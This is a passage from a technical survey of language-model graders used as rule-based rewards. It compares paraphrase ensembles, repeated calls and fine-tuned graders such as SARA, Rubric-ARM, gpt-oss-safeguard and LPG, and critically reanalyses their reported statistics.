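At 0.6, the ensemble changes very little but requires five times as many calls. Voting also reinforces whichever verdict the grader already gives more often. If a violation is real but the grader detects it under only 40% of wordings, a majority vote of five detects it 32% of the time.

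For close cases, the mean makes a better reward than the majority because it does not force a yes-or-no decision. When the grader returns a given verdict with probability 0.6, the standard deviation of the reward term is 0.49 for a single verdict, 0.47 for a majority of five and 0.22 for the mean of five. At 0.9, the majority varies slightly less than the mean (0.09 against 0.13), and both vary much less than a single verdict (0.30).

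### The Prompt Lottery study

Subasic and colleagues at Upwork measured how often paraphrasing a prompt changes the verdict, and compared ways of combining verdicts across paraphrases. The graders were GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. The researchers paired 12 datasets with six kinds of grading task to get 33 configurations, and each model graded each configuration under the original prompt and its four paraphrases, for a total of 825 conditions. Some tasks were yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies, and others were ratings of correctness, support by evidence, or general quality on a five- or ten-point scale. The prompts were general grading instructions, not rule texts with clauses and exceptions, and the researchers did not train a model on the verdicts.

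The temperature was almost zero, so most of the variation should come from the wording. Five identical runs had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 (a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts). Ten human annotators working from the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

The study reports two figures for the graders' agreement under paraphrase. In the text, agreement falls from 0.89 to 0.24, but the results in the table by model and task average 0.40. For the effect of wording alone, 0.40 is the safer figure, because 0.24 may also count disagreement between the five models. The passage that gives 0.24 also reports a 32% rate of identical verdicts on yes-or-no tasks, while a later passage reports that the default prompt matched the majority of wordings in 94.7% of yes-or-no cases. These percentages are hard to reconcile if both describe five wordings of one grader, but they are consistent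 if the 32% figure requires all 25 combinations of model and wording to agree.

Agreement also varied widely by task. It was 0.69 for judging whether evidence supports an answer, and Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.90 on that task, as high as in identical runs. For rating general quality on a ten-point scale, agreement was only 0.28.

Some of this instability is probably justified, because the paraphrases are not all equivalent. For general quality, one prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as criteria. Another lists coherence, informativeness and how well the response meets the user's needs, and a third lists accuracy and completeness. A creative but incomplete answer could deserve different scores under these prompts. In the yes-or-no tasks, the grader decides whether a reply is "understandable" under one prompt and whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend",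 which is a higher bar, under another. Three annotators rated how closely each pair of prompts described the same task, and their ratings averaged 76 out of 100.

It is also unclear how much of the result carries over to current graders. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1 and concluded that the problem persists in stronger models. But they measured how well the two models agreed with each other, which provides little evidence of how stable GPT-5.1 is when the prompt changes.

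### Does consensus win by dropping the hard cases?

Three of the datasets have public human ratings, so the researchers could test each way of combining the five verdicts against those ratings. The table shows the correlations. The majority rule takes the most common score, and the consensus rule requires more than half of the wordings to give the same score. The figures for the default prompt come from a separate comparison in the same study.

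| Dataset | Default prompt alone | Majority | Mean | Consensus, other items dropped | Consensus, mean for other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the consensus rule because it has the highest correlation on all three datasets. But it is the only rule that discards items, and it discards those on which the wordings disagree, which are likely to be the hardest. In the last column, which includes every item and so allows a fairer comparison, the consensus rule does worse than the mean on two of the three datasets. On Upheld it does better, 0.61 against 0.54, but both have the same confidence interval, 0.48 to 0.62. The advantage of consensus therefore seems to come mostly from leaving out hard cases.

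The plain mean beat the default prompt on all three datasets, which is the best evidence here for a paraphrase ensemble. Majority voting did worse than the default prompt on two of them. It also discards information on a graded scale. For example, the scores 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 have a mean of 4 but no single most common value.

Dropping items may be harmless when a researcher evaluates a model, but a training run needs a reward for every trajectory. On the tasks with graded scales, 41% of cases still had no consensus after five wordings. The default prompt matched a consensus in 44% of cases. If that is a share of all cases, which is the only plausible reading for a prompt of middling quality, the default prompt matched the consensus about three times out of four when one existed. The researchers conclude that more than half of single-prompt verdicts disagree with the consensus, which is too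 strong because it counts many cases that had no consensus.

Whether a grader should abstain depends on how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong verdict. Feng and colleagues assigned a loss of 1 to a wrong verdict and $c$ to an abstention. They had graders choose the better of two answers by a vote of four calls. When they lowered the temperature for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, wrong decisions fell by 12.8 percentage points and abstentions rose by 14.7, which is an improvement only if $c$ is less than about 0.87. Breaking two-to-two ties with a coin flip instead of abstaining changed the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by almost ten points. An odd number of wordings avoids such ties when every verdict is yes or no, but an unreadable output can still cause one.

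### Skipping the extra calls

Subasic and colleagues also tried to save calls by predicting when the first, default verdict would match the consensus. They trained a small classifier, based on the DeBERTa language model, on about 370,000 examples. It uses the conversation and the grading prompt to predict whether to accept the default verdict or collect more.

They report that this cuts the average from 5 calls to 1.99. Without the classifier, a developer who stopped whenever the first three wordings agreed would need 4.25 calls on the graded tasks. The classifier correctly accepts 69.4% of the cases in which the first verdict matches the consensus, and the researchers calculate

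$$0.694 \times 1 + 0.306 \times 4.25 \approx 1.99$$

The estimate of 2 calls per case assumes that 69.4% of all cases need only one call, but that percentage applies only to stable cases. On graded tasks, 44% of cases were stable. The classifier also wrongly accepts 15% of unstable cases, so it would accept about 39% of all cases, and the average would be close to 3 calls. The estimate of 2 is about right for yes-or-no tasks, where nearly all cases were stable.

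For those tasks, the researchers advise skipping the ensemble. This is risky for a rule-conditioned reward because violations may be rare. If 5% of trajectories contain a forbidden deletion, a grader could match the majority verdict 94.7% of the time and still miss nearly every deletion that the majority flags.

### Repeating one wording instead

The main objection to paraphrase ensembles is that calling the grader several times with the same wording might work just as well. Repeated calls need no rewrites or annotators and cannot introduce a faulty paraphrase. Subasic and colleagues concede that they did not compare the two methods with equal numbers of calls, so some of their gains may come from repeated grading rather than varied wording.

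The variance calculation shows what is at stake. Let $b^2$, $w^2$ and $n^2$ be the variances of the shared error, the wording effect and the repeat noise. With $K$ calls, the two methods leave

$$\text{one wording, repeated: } b^2 + w^2 + \frac{n^2}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{K wordings, once each: } b^2 + \frac{w^2 + n^2}{K}$$

Both reduce repeat noise equally, but only the paraphrases reduce the wording effect. In this model, paraphrases never do worse as long as the rewrites are on average as accurate as the original. But if the wording effect is small, they do almost no better.

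Feng and colleagues measured repeat noise and the wording effect in two open-weight graders, using 40 items and 48 wordings, some of which only changed the order of five sentences. They did not have people check that the wordings were equivalent. For Qwen3.6-27B at temperature 1, repeat noise was 0.354 on their scale and the wording effect was 0.011. At temperature 0, repeat noise fell to 0.006 and the wording effect rose to 0.054. Google's Gemma4-31B showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

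A lower temperature makes wording matter more because it turns small differences in probability into large ones. Suppose a grader at temperature 1 answers "violation" 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature 0 it always gives the likelier answer, which is "violation" under the first wording but not the second. Verdicts no longer vary between reruns, but the gap between the wordings has grown from 20 percentage points to 100. A developer who sets the temperature to zero to get consistent verdicts may therefore be hiding the inconsistency, since rerunning one prompt will no longer reveal it.

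We can use these measurements to compare one wording with two when each method uses four calls and shows the two candidate answers equally often in both orders. At temperature 1, the predicted variance of the result around the grader's own average is 0.100 with one wording and 0.094 with two, a reduction that barely justifies the extra work. At temperature 0, a second wording would cut the variance from 0.055 to 0.028. Feng and colleagues collected actual votes with two wordings and found variances close to these predictions, 0.096 at temperature 1 and 0.029 at temperature 0. These figures measure only stability, and a grader's own average can be wrong.

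The same reasoning applies to the safety graders that Weng and colleagues tested at temperature zero. Almost all of Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdict flips came from the wording, so averaging over paraphrases would help, but repeating the same prompt would hardly help at all. GPT-5.4-mini's flips on that rule text were mostly noise between identical runs, so repetition would help nearly as much as paraphrasing.

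Averaging repeated scores can raise a grader's accuracy even without rewording the prompt. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had graders score four responses to each of 1,753 prompts and counted a case as correct if the best response scored higher than the other three. GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time with one call per response and 81.5% with the mean of eight, and most of the gain came from the first three calls. Even at temperature 0, averaging eight calls raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

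Much of this gain comes from breaking ties, which Lail and Markham counted as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of cases to 4.5% when they averaged eight scores. If each tie had been between the best response and one other, and a coin flip had settled it, accuracy would have risen only from about 82% to 84%. Averaging still helps tell similar responses apart, but it may improve judgement by much less than ten points.

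The test by Peng and colleagues is closer to a rule-conditioned reward, since their graders decided whether a trajectory satisfied one criterion. Repeated voting with a single prompt helped more on coding trajectories than on research reports. The gain levelled off after three to five votes, and the researchers note that more votes cannot correct errors that a grader makes consistently. Paraphrases could correct those that depend on the wording, but the test did not include any.

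A developer can settle the question for a particular grader with a small pilot that runs each of a few wordings at least twice on the same trajectories. The repeats are essential for separating wording effects from noise between runs. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B identical prompts under different labels, they measured an apparent wording effect of 0.041 from two runs per prompt. Correcting for that noise reduced it to −0.005, effectively zero.

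### Learned weights and averaged training labels

The mean gives every verdict the same weight, but a developer with labelled data can try to learn a better way to combine them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained small models to combine the scores of ten graders. Each grader applied a different criterion, such as truthfulness or clarity, rather than a paraphrase of one rule. The target ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive.

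On 2,000 examples, a simple average of the ten scores explained 49.8% of the variance in the target ratings. A small neural network explained 57.8%, and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each grader, explained 57.5%. But rescaling the average linearly raised its figure to 54.4%, so more than half of the improvement came from matching the scale of the ratings rather than from weighting the graders. The learned models had a clearer advantage when the researchers distorted the graders' scores, for example by making them harsher or more lenient. The simple average then lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned models stayed fairly stable.

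A learned combination would have less to learn from paraphrases than from ten different criteria, because the verdicts are more alike and Subasic and colleagues found no wording that was consistently better than the others across datasets. It might still reveal that a grader is too lenient whenever the exception comes first, but this would require reliable labels, and a developer who has those could also use them to find and remove the bad wording.

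Averaging over wordings has already produced training labels in mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, generated labels for such a model from the probabilities that another language model assigns to possible answers. A good step should make the correct answer more probable and wrong answers less so. For a step $s$ and prompt template $k$, let $\Delta_k(a)$ be the change in the log-probability of answer $a$ when the step is added to the problem. The label is

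$$\hat r(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\Delta_k(A) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_k(\tilde A_m)\right]$$

where $A$ is the correct answer and $\tilde A_1, \dots, \tilde A_M$ are wrong ones. The researchers averaged over four templates that give the same instruction in slightly different words, because a single template could bias the estimate. If a step scores 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 under the four templates, its label before rescaling is 0.8. These are continuous values, so the average keeps small differences that a majority vote would erase.

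Lee and colleagues labelled 80,000 solutions this way and trained a process reward model on them. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, the model scored 34.6, against 27.7 for one whose labels came from the usual method of completing each partial solution many times. The new labels also took 84% less time to produce. The comparison covers the method as a whole, so it does not show how much the four templates contributed. Lee and colleagues also did not use the model for reinforcement learning. However, a developer could use a similar design to get the benefit of paraphrases with less computation, by running the ensemble once to label a fixed set of trajectories and training a grader on the averaged verdicts. The grader would then need only one call per trajectory during the training run.

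## Training a dedicated grader

A paraphrase ensemble has to average out the effect of wording every time it grades a response. A developer can instead train a grader to give the same verdict under every equivalent wording, and then call it only once per response. No vendor can update this grader partway through a training run, and the developer can read the exact probability behind each verdict. However, the grader's verdicts may still change under rewordings that weren't in its training data, or they may become stable because they no longer depend on the rules.

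### Four ways to train for stability

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on many rule texts. Each example contains a trajectory, a rule text and the correct verdict under that text. If the same trajectory appears under different rules with different verdicts, the grader can't succeed by judging the trajectory alone.

Augmentation adds copies of an example to the training data with the clauses reordered or reworded and the verdict unchanged. A consistency penalty increases the training loss when the grader's outputs differ between two equivalent wordings. Distillation uses a mode of grading in which the model is already consistent, such as judging one clause at a time, to produce training targets for a less consistent mode.

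A generic loss with a consistency penalty looks like this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\ell\big(g_\theta(x, R),\, v\big) + \lambda\, D\big(g_\theta(x, R),\, g_\theta(x, R')\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a trajectory, $R$ is a rule text, $R'$ is an equivalent rewrite of it, and $v$ is the correct verdict. The grader with weights $\theta$ outputs $g_\theta(x, R)$, its probability that the trajectory violates the rules. $\ell$ measures the distance between the grader's output and the correct verdict, and $D$ measures the distance between its outputs for $R$ and $R'$. $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to correctness, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples.

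Suppose the grader gives the deleted log files a probability of 0.9 under the original clause and 0.5 when the exception comes first, and the correct verdict is 1. With squared distances and $\lambda = 1$, the error against the label is 0.01 and the disagreement is 0.16, so training mainly reduces the disagreement. If the grader gave 0.2 under both wordings, the disagreement would be zero and only the error against the label would penalize the mistake. A consistency penalty therefore can't remove an error that the grader makes under both wordings, but it needs no label, so a developer can apply it to trajectories that nobody has judged.

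Augmentation already contains a weak version of this penalty. If $a$ and $b$ are the outputs under two wordings and $m$ is their mean, then

$$(a - v)^2 + (b - v)^2 = 2\,(m - v)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)^2$$

Training on both copies therefore penalises the difference between their scores, but the weight of that penalty relative to the error is fixed. Adding an explicit penalty lets the developer choose the weight.

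Both methods depend on rewrites that preserve the rule's meaning. If "should avoid" is included as a rewrite of "must not", the grader learns to ignore the difference, and it may do the same with every other rule text.

### A paraphrase penalty for responses

The best-known test of such a penalty, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), studied conventional reward models, which score a response to a prompt without any written rules. Its benchmark alters the prompts and responses of an older benchmark, RewardBench, in 28 ways that should not change which of two responses is better. Some alterations are paraphrases, and others add typos, quotation marks or irrelevant text. Changing only the format of the final answer to mathematics problems could lower a model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

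To make a reward model steadier, the researchers had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response in the training data. Their loss was the squared error against the response's rating, plus ten times the squared difference between the scores for the original and the paraphrase. By the identity above, this loss weights agreement about forty times as heavily as augmentation does. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts, which worked less well in preliminary experiments. This is weak evidence that the method may also work less well on rule texts.

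The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for a standard reward model and then for one trained with the penalty. The last column gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the only change is a paraphrase.

| Subset | Original items | Altered items | Loss from paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
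| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the penalty roughly halves the accuracy lost when Chat Hard items are altered, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items. On Safety, the penalised model is less accurate on both original and altered items. They consider accuracy on altered items the better measure, since a model can do well on the originals by picking up quirks of the benchmark. The penalty raises that accuracy by three to four points on three of the four subsets, and augmentation raises it by less. The penalty's effect on paraphrases, the only alteration used in training, is surprisingly uneven.

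The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, and in some experiments fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses. A language model judge preferred the results from the penalised reward model in up to 59% of cases. Some of this evidence comes from training, but none from reinforcement learning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tests later reward models on the same benchmark, so its results there also concern altered prompts and responses rather than reworded rules.

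### Learning from single-clause grading

Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), the method in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, comes closer to a rule-conditioned reward. It addresses how a grader's verdicts change when it judges several clauses in one prompt. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer about business ethics on three criteria. When it judged factual support alone, the model gave 3 out of 5 and wrote that the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. With the other two criteria in the prompt, it gave 2 and wrote that the answer offered no factual evidence.

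This interference grows with the number of clauses. ResearchQA is a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4. When Qwen3-32B scored two of these criteria in one prompt, its scores differed by 0.20 on average from the scores it gave when judging each criterion separately. With eight criteria in the prompt, the average difference was 0.36.

SARA uses the model's own single-clause grading to correct its joint grading. Each training step works as follows:

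1. The grader writes a joint evaluation, with an analysis and a verdict for each clause. The clauses come in random order, and sometimes the prompt also contains irrelevant clauses from other conversations.
2. A program separates the analyses from the structural text, which includes the verdicts and the formatting.
3. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads each analysis with only the relevant clause in its prompt and computes a probability for every possible next word.
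4. Training moves the grader's own word probabilities, computed with all the clauses in the prompt, towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the grader's, which keeps the targets from jumping about. The method has two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t\in A_i} D_1\big(p_t(R),\, q_t(r_i)\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} D_2\big(p_t(R),\, q_t(R)\big)$$

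At position $t$ in the evaluation, $p_t(R)$ is the grader's distribution over the next word given the whole rule text $R$. The teacher's distribution is $q_t(r_i)$ given only clause $r_i$, and $q_t(R)$ given all of $R$. $A_i$ is the set of positions in the analysis of clause $i$, $A$ is the union of these sets over all $n$ clauses, and $S$ is the set of structural positions. $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how far apart two distributions are. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$, the model stopped following the required format within tens of training steps.

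SARA copies the reasoning that leads to the single-clause verdicts rather than the verdicts themselves, because the verdicts are part of the structural text. It relies on the verdicts to follow from that reasoning.

The researchers trained four open-weight graders and tested them on held-out material from HealthBench (yes-or-no verdicts), ResearchQA and FLASK (three skills scored from 1 to 5). The table gives the exact match before and after training. Exact match is the share of items on which every joint verdict equals the corresponding separate verdict.

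| Grader | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | .22 → .34 | .22 → .59 | .41 → .52 |
| Qwen3-14B | .34 → .38 | .23 → .52 | .41 → .55 |
| Qwen3-32B | .36 → .36 | .25 → .42 | .41 → .59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .08 → .18 | .12 → .34 | .24 → .41 |

The large gains on ResearchQA extend to clause order. Qwen3-8B's exact match between shuffled versions of the same list rose from .30 to .59. With irrelevant clauses added, it rose from .26 to .62.

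Qwen3-32B gained nothing on HealthBench, and its agreement on individual clauses slipped from 88.7% to 88.1%. The researchers attribute this to the model already being fairly consistent and to yes-or-no verdicts providing a coarse training signal. The first reason is doubtful, since Qwen3-14B started nearly as high, at 87.4%, and reached 90.3%. Chance may matter more. The researchers kept a tenth of each dataset for testing, which is about 50 conversations for HealthBench. Qwen3-14B's rise from .34 to .38 therefore amounts to two conversations. Qwen3-8B's gain on ResearchQA, which has about 100 test items, is far too big to be luck.

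Some of the stability carries over to datasets the model wasn't trained on. After training on ResearchQA alone, Qwen3-14B's agreement on individual criteria rose from 72% to 82% on FLASK, slightly more than after training on FLASK itself, but by less than two points on HealthBench. The method works less well for models that reason at length before they answer. When Qwen3-14B reasoned this way, its exact match on ResearchQA rose only from .22 to .29, because a program can't easily tell which part of the reasoning concerns which clause.

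### Plain fine-tuning does about as well

The researchers compared SARA with a much simpler method. They collected Qwen3-14B's single-clause evaluations, combined them into joint evaluations, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce these. On ResearchQA, the simpler method was slightly more consistent, with an exact match of .54 against SARA's .52.

The main argument for SARA is that it changes the model less. When the trained graders judged one criterion at a time, 10.8% of verdicts differed from the original model's after plain fine-tuning and 7.5% after SARA. The original model's single-criterion verdicts were meant to be the standard, so fewer changes are better. Still, the difference is modest for a method that needs a second model, two losses and a program to split the text, and a verdict that differs from the original model's is not necessarily wrong.

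To check quality, the researchers measured agreement with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench. They conclude that training preserved or improved it. For joint grading, that is true of three of the four models, but Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Before training, this model had agreed with GPT-4.1 less often when judging clauses separately (72.9%) than when judging them together, so SARA was training it to imitate its weaker judgments. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B also started out better at joint grading and still improved.

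Clauses that depend on each other pose a bigger problem. A teacher that sees only the deletion clause may accept "go ahead and tidy up" as confirmation even if another clause rules that out. Training would then teach the grader to ignore the definition it needs. The researchers acknowledge that other clauses can supply useful context and that SARA can't distinguish such context from interference. As with separate grading, the remedy is to copy the definitions into each clause the teacher reads.

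SARA varies the selection and order of clauses but never their wording, and the researchers did not test reworded clauses. A developer could adapt the design by having the teacher read each analysis under several wordings of the clause and training the grader to match the teacher's average output.

### FairJudge and the rubric-trained reward models

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains graders for a different kind of consistency. A grader that scores two answers separately may give the first a higher score, then prefer the second when comparing them directly. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to judge with a written rubric in its prompt. Preference training then contrasts sound judgments with judgments swayed by the order, length or format of the answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards consistency between separate scores and direct comparisons.

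The 8-billion-parameter version was consistent in 65.5% of cases, against 60.6% for the model it started from, so about a third of its judgments still conflicted. Its agreement with human annotators on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. According to the formula, a side-by-side choice earns the "consistency" reward if it matches the reference scores in the training data, not the grader's own scores. The grader therefore becomes consistent only insofar as it becomes correct in both scoring and side-by-side comparison. The advantage is that it can't earn the reward by making the same mistake in both. Yang and colleagues did not measure the effect of rewording the rubric.

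In other projects, a model writes the rules. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, built a large collection of prompts with matching rubrics. They derived each rubric by contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one, which yields explicit requirements ("hard rules") and broader qualities ("principles"). Their grader, Rubric-RM, beat other reward models of its size by 8.4% across several benchmarks. This result measures the grader's accuracy but doesn't show how rewording a rubric would affect its judgments.

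*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, Rubric-ARM, which trains the rubric writer and the grader in turns. The grader trains first, with the writer held fixed, and is rewarded for choosing the response that the dataset marks as preferred. The writer then trains with the grader held fixed, and is rewarded for rubrics that lead the grader to the right choice. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on a set of reward-model benchmarks, against 70.1 for Rubric-RM and 58.9 for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics. A majority vote of five raised Rubric-ARM's score to 76.2, so some noise remained after training.

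Rubric-ARM, unlike most graders in this area, has been used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with it raised the model's average score on instruction-following and preference benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4. Training with another grader, RM-R1, raised the score to 52.3. Each Rubric-ARM reward combined two comparisons of the same responses in opposite orders, which is a small ensemble over response order.

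Rubric-ARM's grader is trained on many rubrics, but its training does not require it to give the same verdict under two wordings of one rubric. The training does not strictly require it to use the rubric either. The preferred response is the same whatever the rubric contains, so a grader could comment on every criterion and then choose by general impression without being penalized. The main experiments shuffle the responses during training but do not test the grader on reworded rubrics.

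### The overfitting objection

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) make the standard objection to fine-tuned graders in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They examined four open graders of that time (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) and argued that fine-tuning had turned each into a "task-specific classifier", a model that has learned which answers tend to get good marks in its training data and no longer follows instructions about how to judge.

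They had three main pieces of evidence. First, the graders did well on their own test sets and badly on each other's. Prometheus, which was trained to score single answers, was right only 24.6% of the time when picking the better of two answers from JudgeLM's test set. Second, changing the instructions seemed to make little difference. Auto-J spotted invented facts in dialogues with 63.1% accuracy when given a prompt about factual accuracy and 64.5% with its usual general prompt, while GPT-4 reached 84.5%. Finally, they trained DeBERTa, a classifier about twenty times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter graders, on the same data. It nearly matched the larger models on three of the four test sets, and on JudgeLM's test set its verdicts resembled theirs much more than GPT-4's.

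If this is right, a fine-tuned grader could pass every rewording test by ignoring its instructions, like the prompted graders that kept their verdicts when a criterion was reversed.

The evidence is slightly less uniform than Huang and colleagues suggest. On a safety benchmark, a safety-specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so that grader had not lost all ability to follow instructions. The four graders also came from much weaker base models than today's, and most of them learned from one fixed prompt format. Training on many rule texts, so that the grader has to read them, is evidently not enough on its own. Prometheus had already trained on thousands of criteria, and it too did no better with a prompt about factual accuracy than without one.

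### Graders trained to read any rule text

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are the strongest counterexample to the objection. They are two open-weight reasoning models fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models. Each takes a rule text and a piece of content, reasons about how the rules apply, and returns a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave each model several rule texts at once and measured how often it labeled the content correctly under all of them. The table shows the results.

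| Size | Base model (gpt-oss) | Fine-tuned grader (gpt-oss-safeguard) |
|---|---|---|
| 120b | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| 20b | 32.1% | 43.6% |

On the same test, the general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal grader, Safety Reasoner, did best with 52.2%. The most informative comparison is with the base models, which differ only in lacking the fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models beat them by 13.8 and 11.5 points. A classifier that ignored the rules could hardly improve this much on a test where the labels depend on which rules apply. However, OpenAI does not report whether the models had already trained on the same rule texts. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark for which OpenAI wrote a short prompt by hand, the gains over the base models were only 2.6 and 4.0 points, and gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both safeguard models. Also, gpt-5-thinking no longer represents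 the best prompted graders well.

OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. If a developer's rules never change, overfitting to them may be acceptable in exchange for accuracy. The evaluations did not test reworded rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter against leaks of confidential data through coding agents, runs gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on the same rules written as prose and as JSON, a design that would suit such a test.

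A grader can accept any rule text and still apply it badly. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested DynaGuard-8B, a safety grader fine-tuned to apply rules that users supply. When they shuffled the list of rules, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. They then took unsafe examples and deleted only the rules that each one violated, which should change the verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first.

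Li and colleagues did not test the model from which DynaGuard was made, so their results don't establish their conclusion that fine-tuning eroded its ability to use the rules. DynaGuard also kept its verdict under shuffling more often than Qwen3-4B did without reasoning (86.7% against 79.6%), but more of its changes were from right to wrong.

The Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) is a grader trained on about 40,000 examples, and the list of rules is almost never the same for any two of them. For each example, a program draws four to ten rules, including every rule the example violates, and shuffles them. In 30% of cases, it also adds one or two rules from a different source. The grader reasons in ten internal vectors instead of written text, which makes it fast, and then outputs a verdict with the numbers of the violated rules.

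LPG's accuracy was 72.2% on a version of the DynaBench benchmark with many shuffled lists and some deleted rules, compared with 73.9% on the original. DynaGuard-4B, which is the same size, fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. Most of LPG's advantage seems to come from training on varied lists, since a version without the internal reasoning still reached 68.1%. But DynaGuard-8B, which is twice the size, scored almost as high as LPG on the altered benchmark (71.8%) without LPG's training data.

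LPG's training varies the selection and order of the rules much more than their wording. Each category in a source becomes a single one-sentence rule, worded the same way wherever it appears. The researchers did not test LPG with reworded rules, and for shuffled lists they report its accuracy but not how often its verdicts change. On a benchmark of web-agent trajectories that was new to LPG, it scored 77.9 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 with no special training for grading, scored 87.8. For agents in unfamiliar settings, a better base model may still help more than specialised training.

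More graders now learn from varied rules. *SingGuard* (2026), which handles images as well as text, trains on different views of its rules and on examples whose labels change when the rules do. *Jev-Guard* (2026) lists several others, including GSPR, which learns to reason across different rule texts and sets of categories. But according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), developers of image graders still typically train and test them under a single fixed set of rules, even LlavaGuard, which is advertised as configurable.

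### The missing test

This work leaves a gap in testing fine-tuned graders on reworded rules. Weng and colleagues ran their certified rewrites only on general prompted models, and the studies of fine-tuned graders mostly vary the responses, the order of the rules or the set of rules. A grader that is steady under shuffling could plausibly also be steadier under rewording, since Wu and colleagues found some transfer from paraphrases to other alterations. But it could easily still be sensitive to rewording, because a model can learn to ignore the position of a clause without learning that an exception means the same at the start of a sentence as at the end.

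The experiment would be fairly simple for an open-weight grader such as gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer would take rule texts that the grader has not trained on, have people certify several rewrites of each, and measure the excess flip rate for the grader and its base model. If the grader was trained on rewrites, the test should use a kind that the training left out. Moved exceptions would be a good choice because they caused the most trouble for two of the prompted graders. The test should also include small edits that change the meaning, such as replacing "must not" with "should avoid", because a low flip rate is only a good sign if the grader still changes its verdicts when the rule's meaning changes.

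## Rewriting rules into a fixed structured form

A developer can rewrite the rules into a canonical form and lock that text, rather than train the grader to handle many wordings. The grader then always gets the same wording, so any effect of the wording is constant. The structure can also reduce this effect, because it leaves the grader fewer decisions that phrasing could influence.

Locking the text adds little for a developer who already uses the same rule text throughout a training run. It is more useful when rules come from many customers or change often. But someone then has to translate each new text into the canonical form, and differences in wording can affect the translation instead of the grading.

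### One clause in four forms

The four common forms differ in how much they leave to the grader. The table shows the file-deletion clause in each.

| Form | The deletion clause in this form | What the grader still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Scope: deletions by the agent. Condition: the file is outside the project folder. Duty: must not delete. Exception: the user confirmed this deletion. Default: if unclear, a violation. | The whole verdict |
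| Checklist | Did the agent delete a file? Was the file outside the project folder? Had the user confirmed this deletion? | The answer to each question |
| Weighted propositions | The same points as statements, with a formula that turns their probabilities into a score | The probability of each statement |
| Logic program | `violation(F) :- deleted(F), outside_project(F), not confirmed(F).` | Whether the user confirmed |

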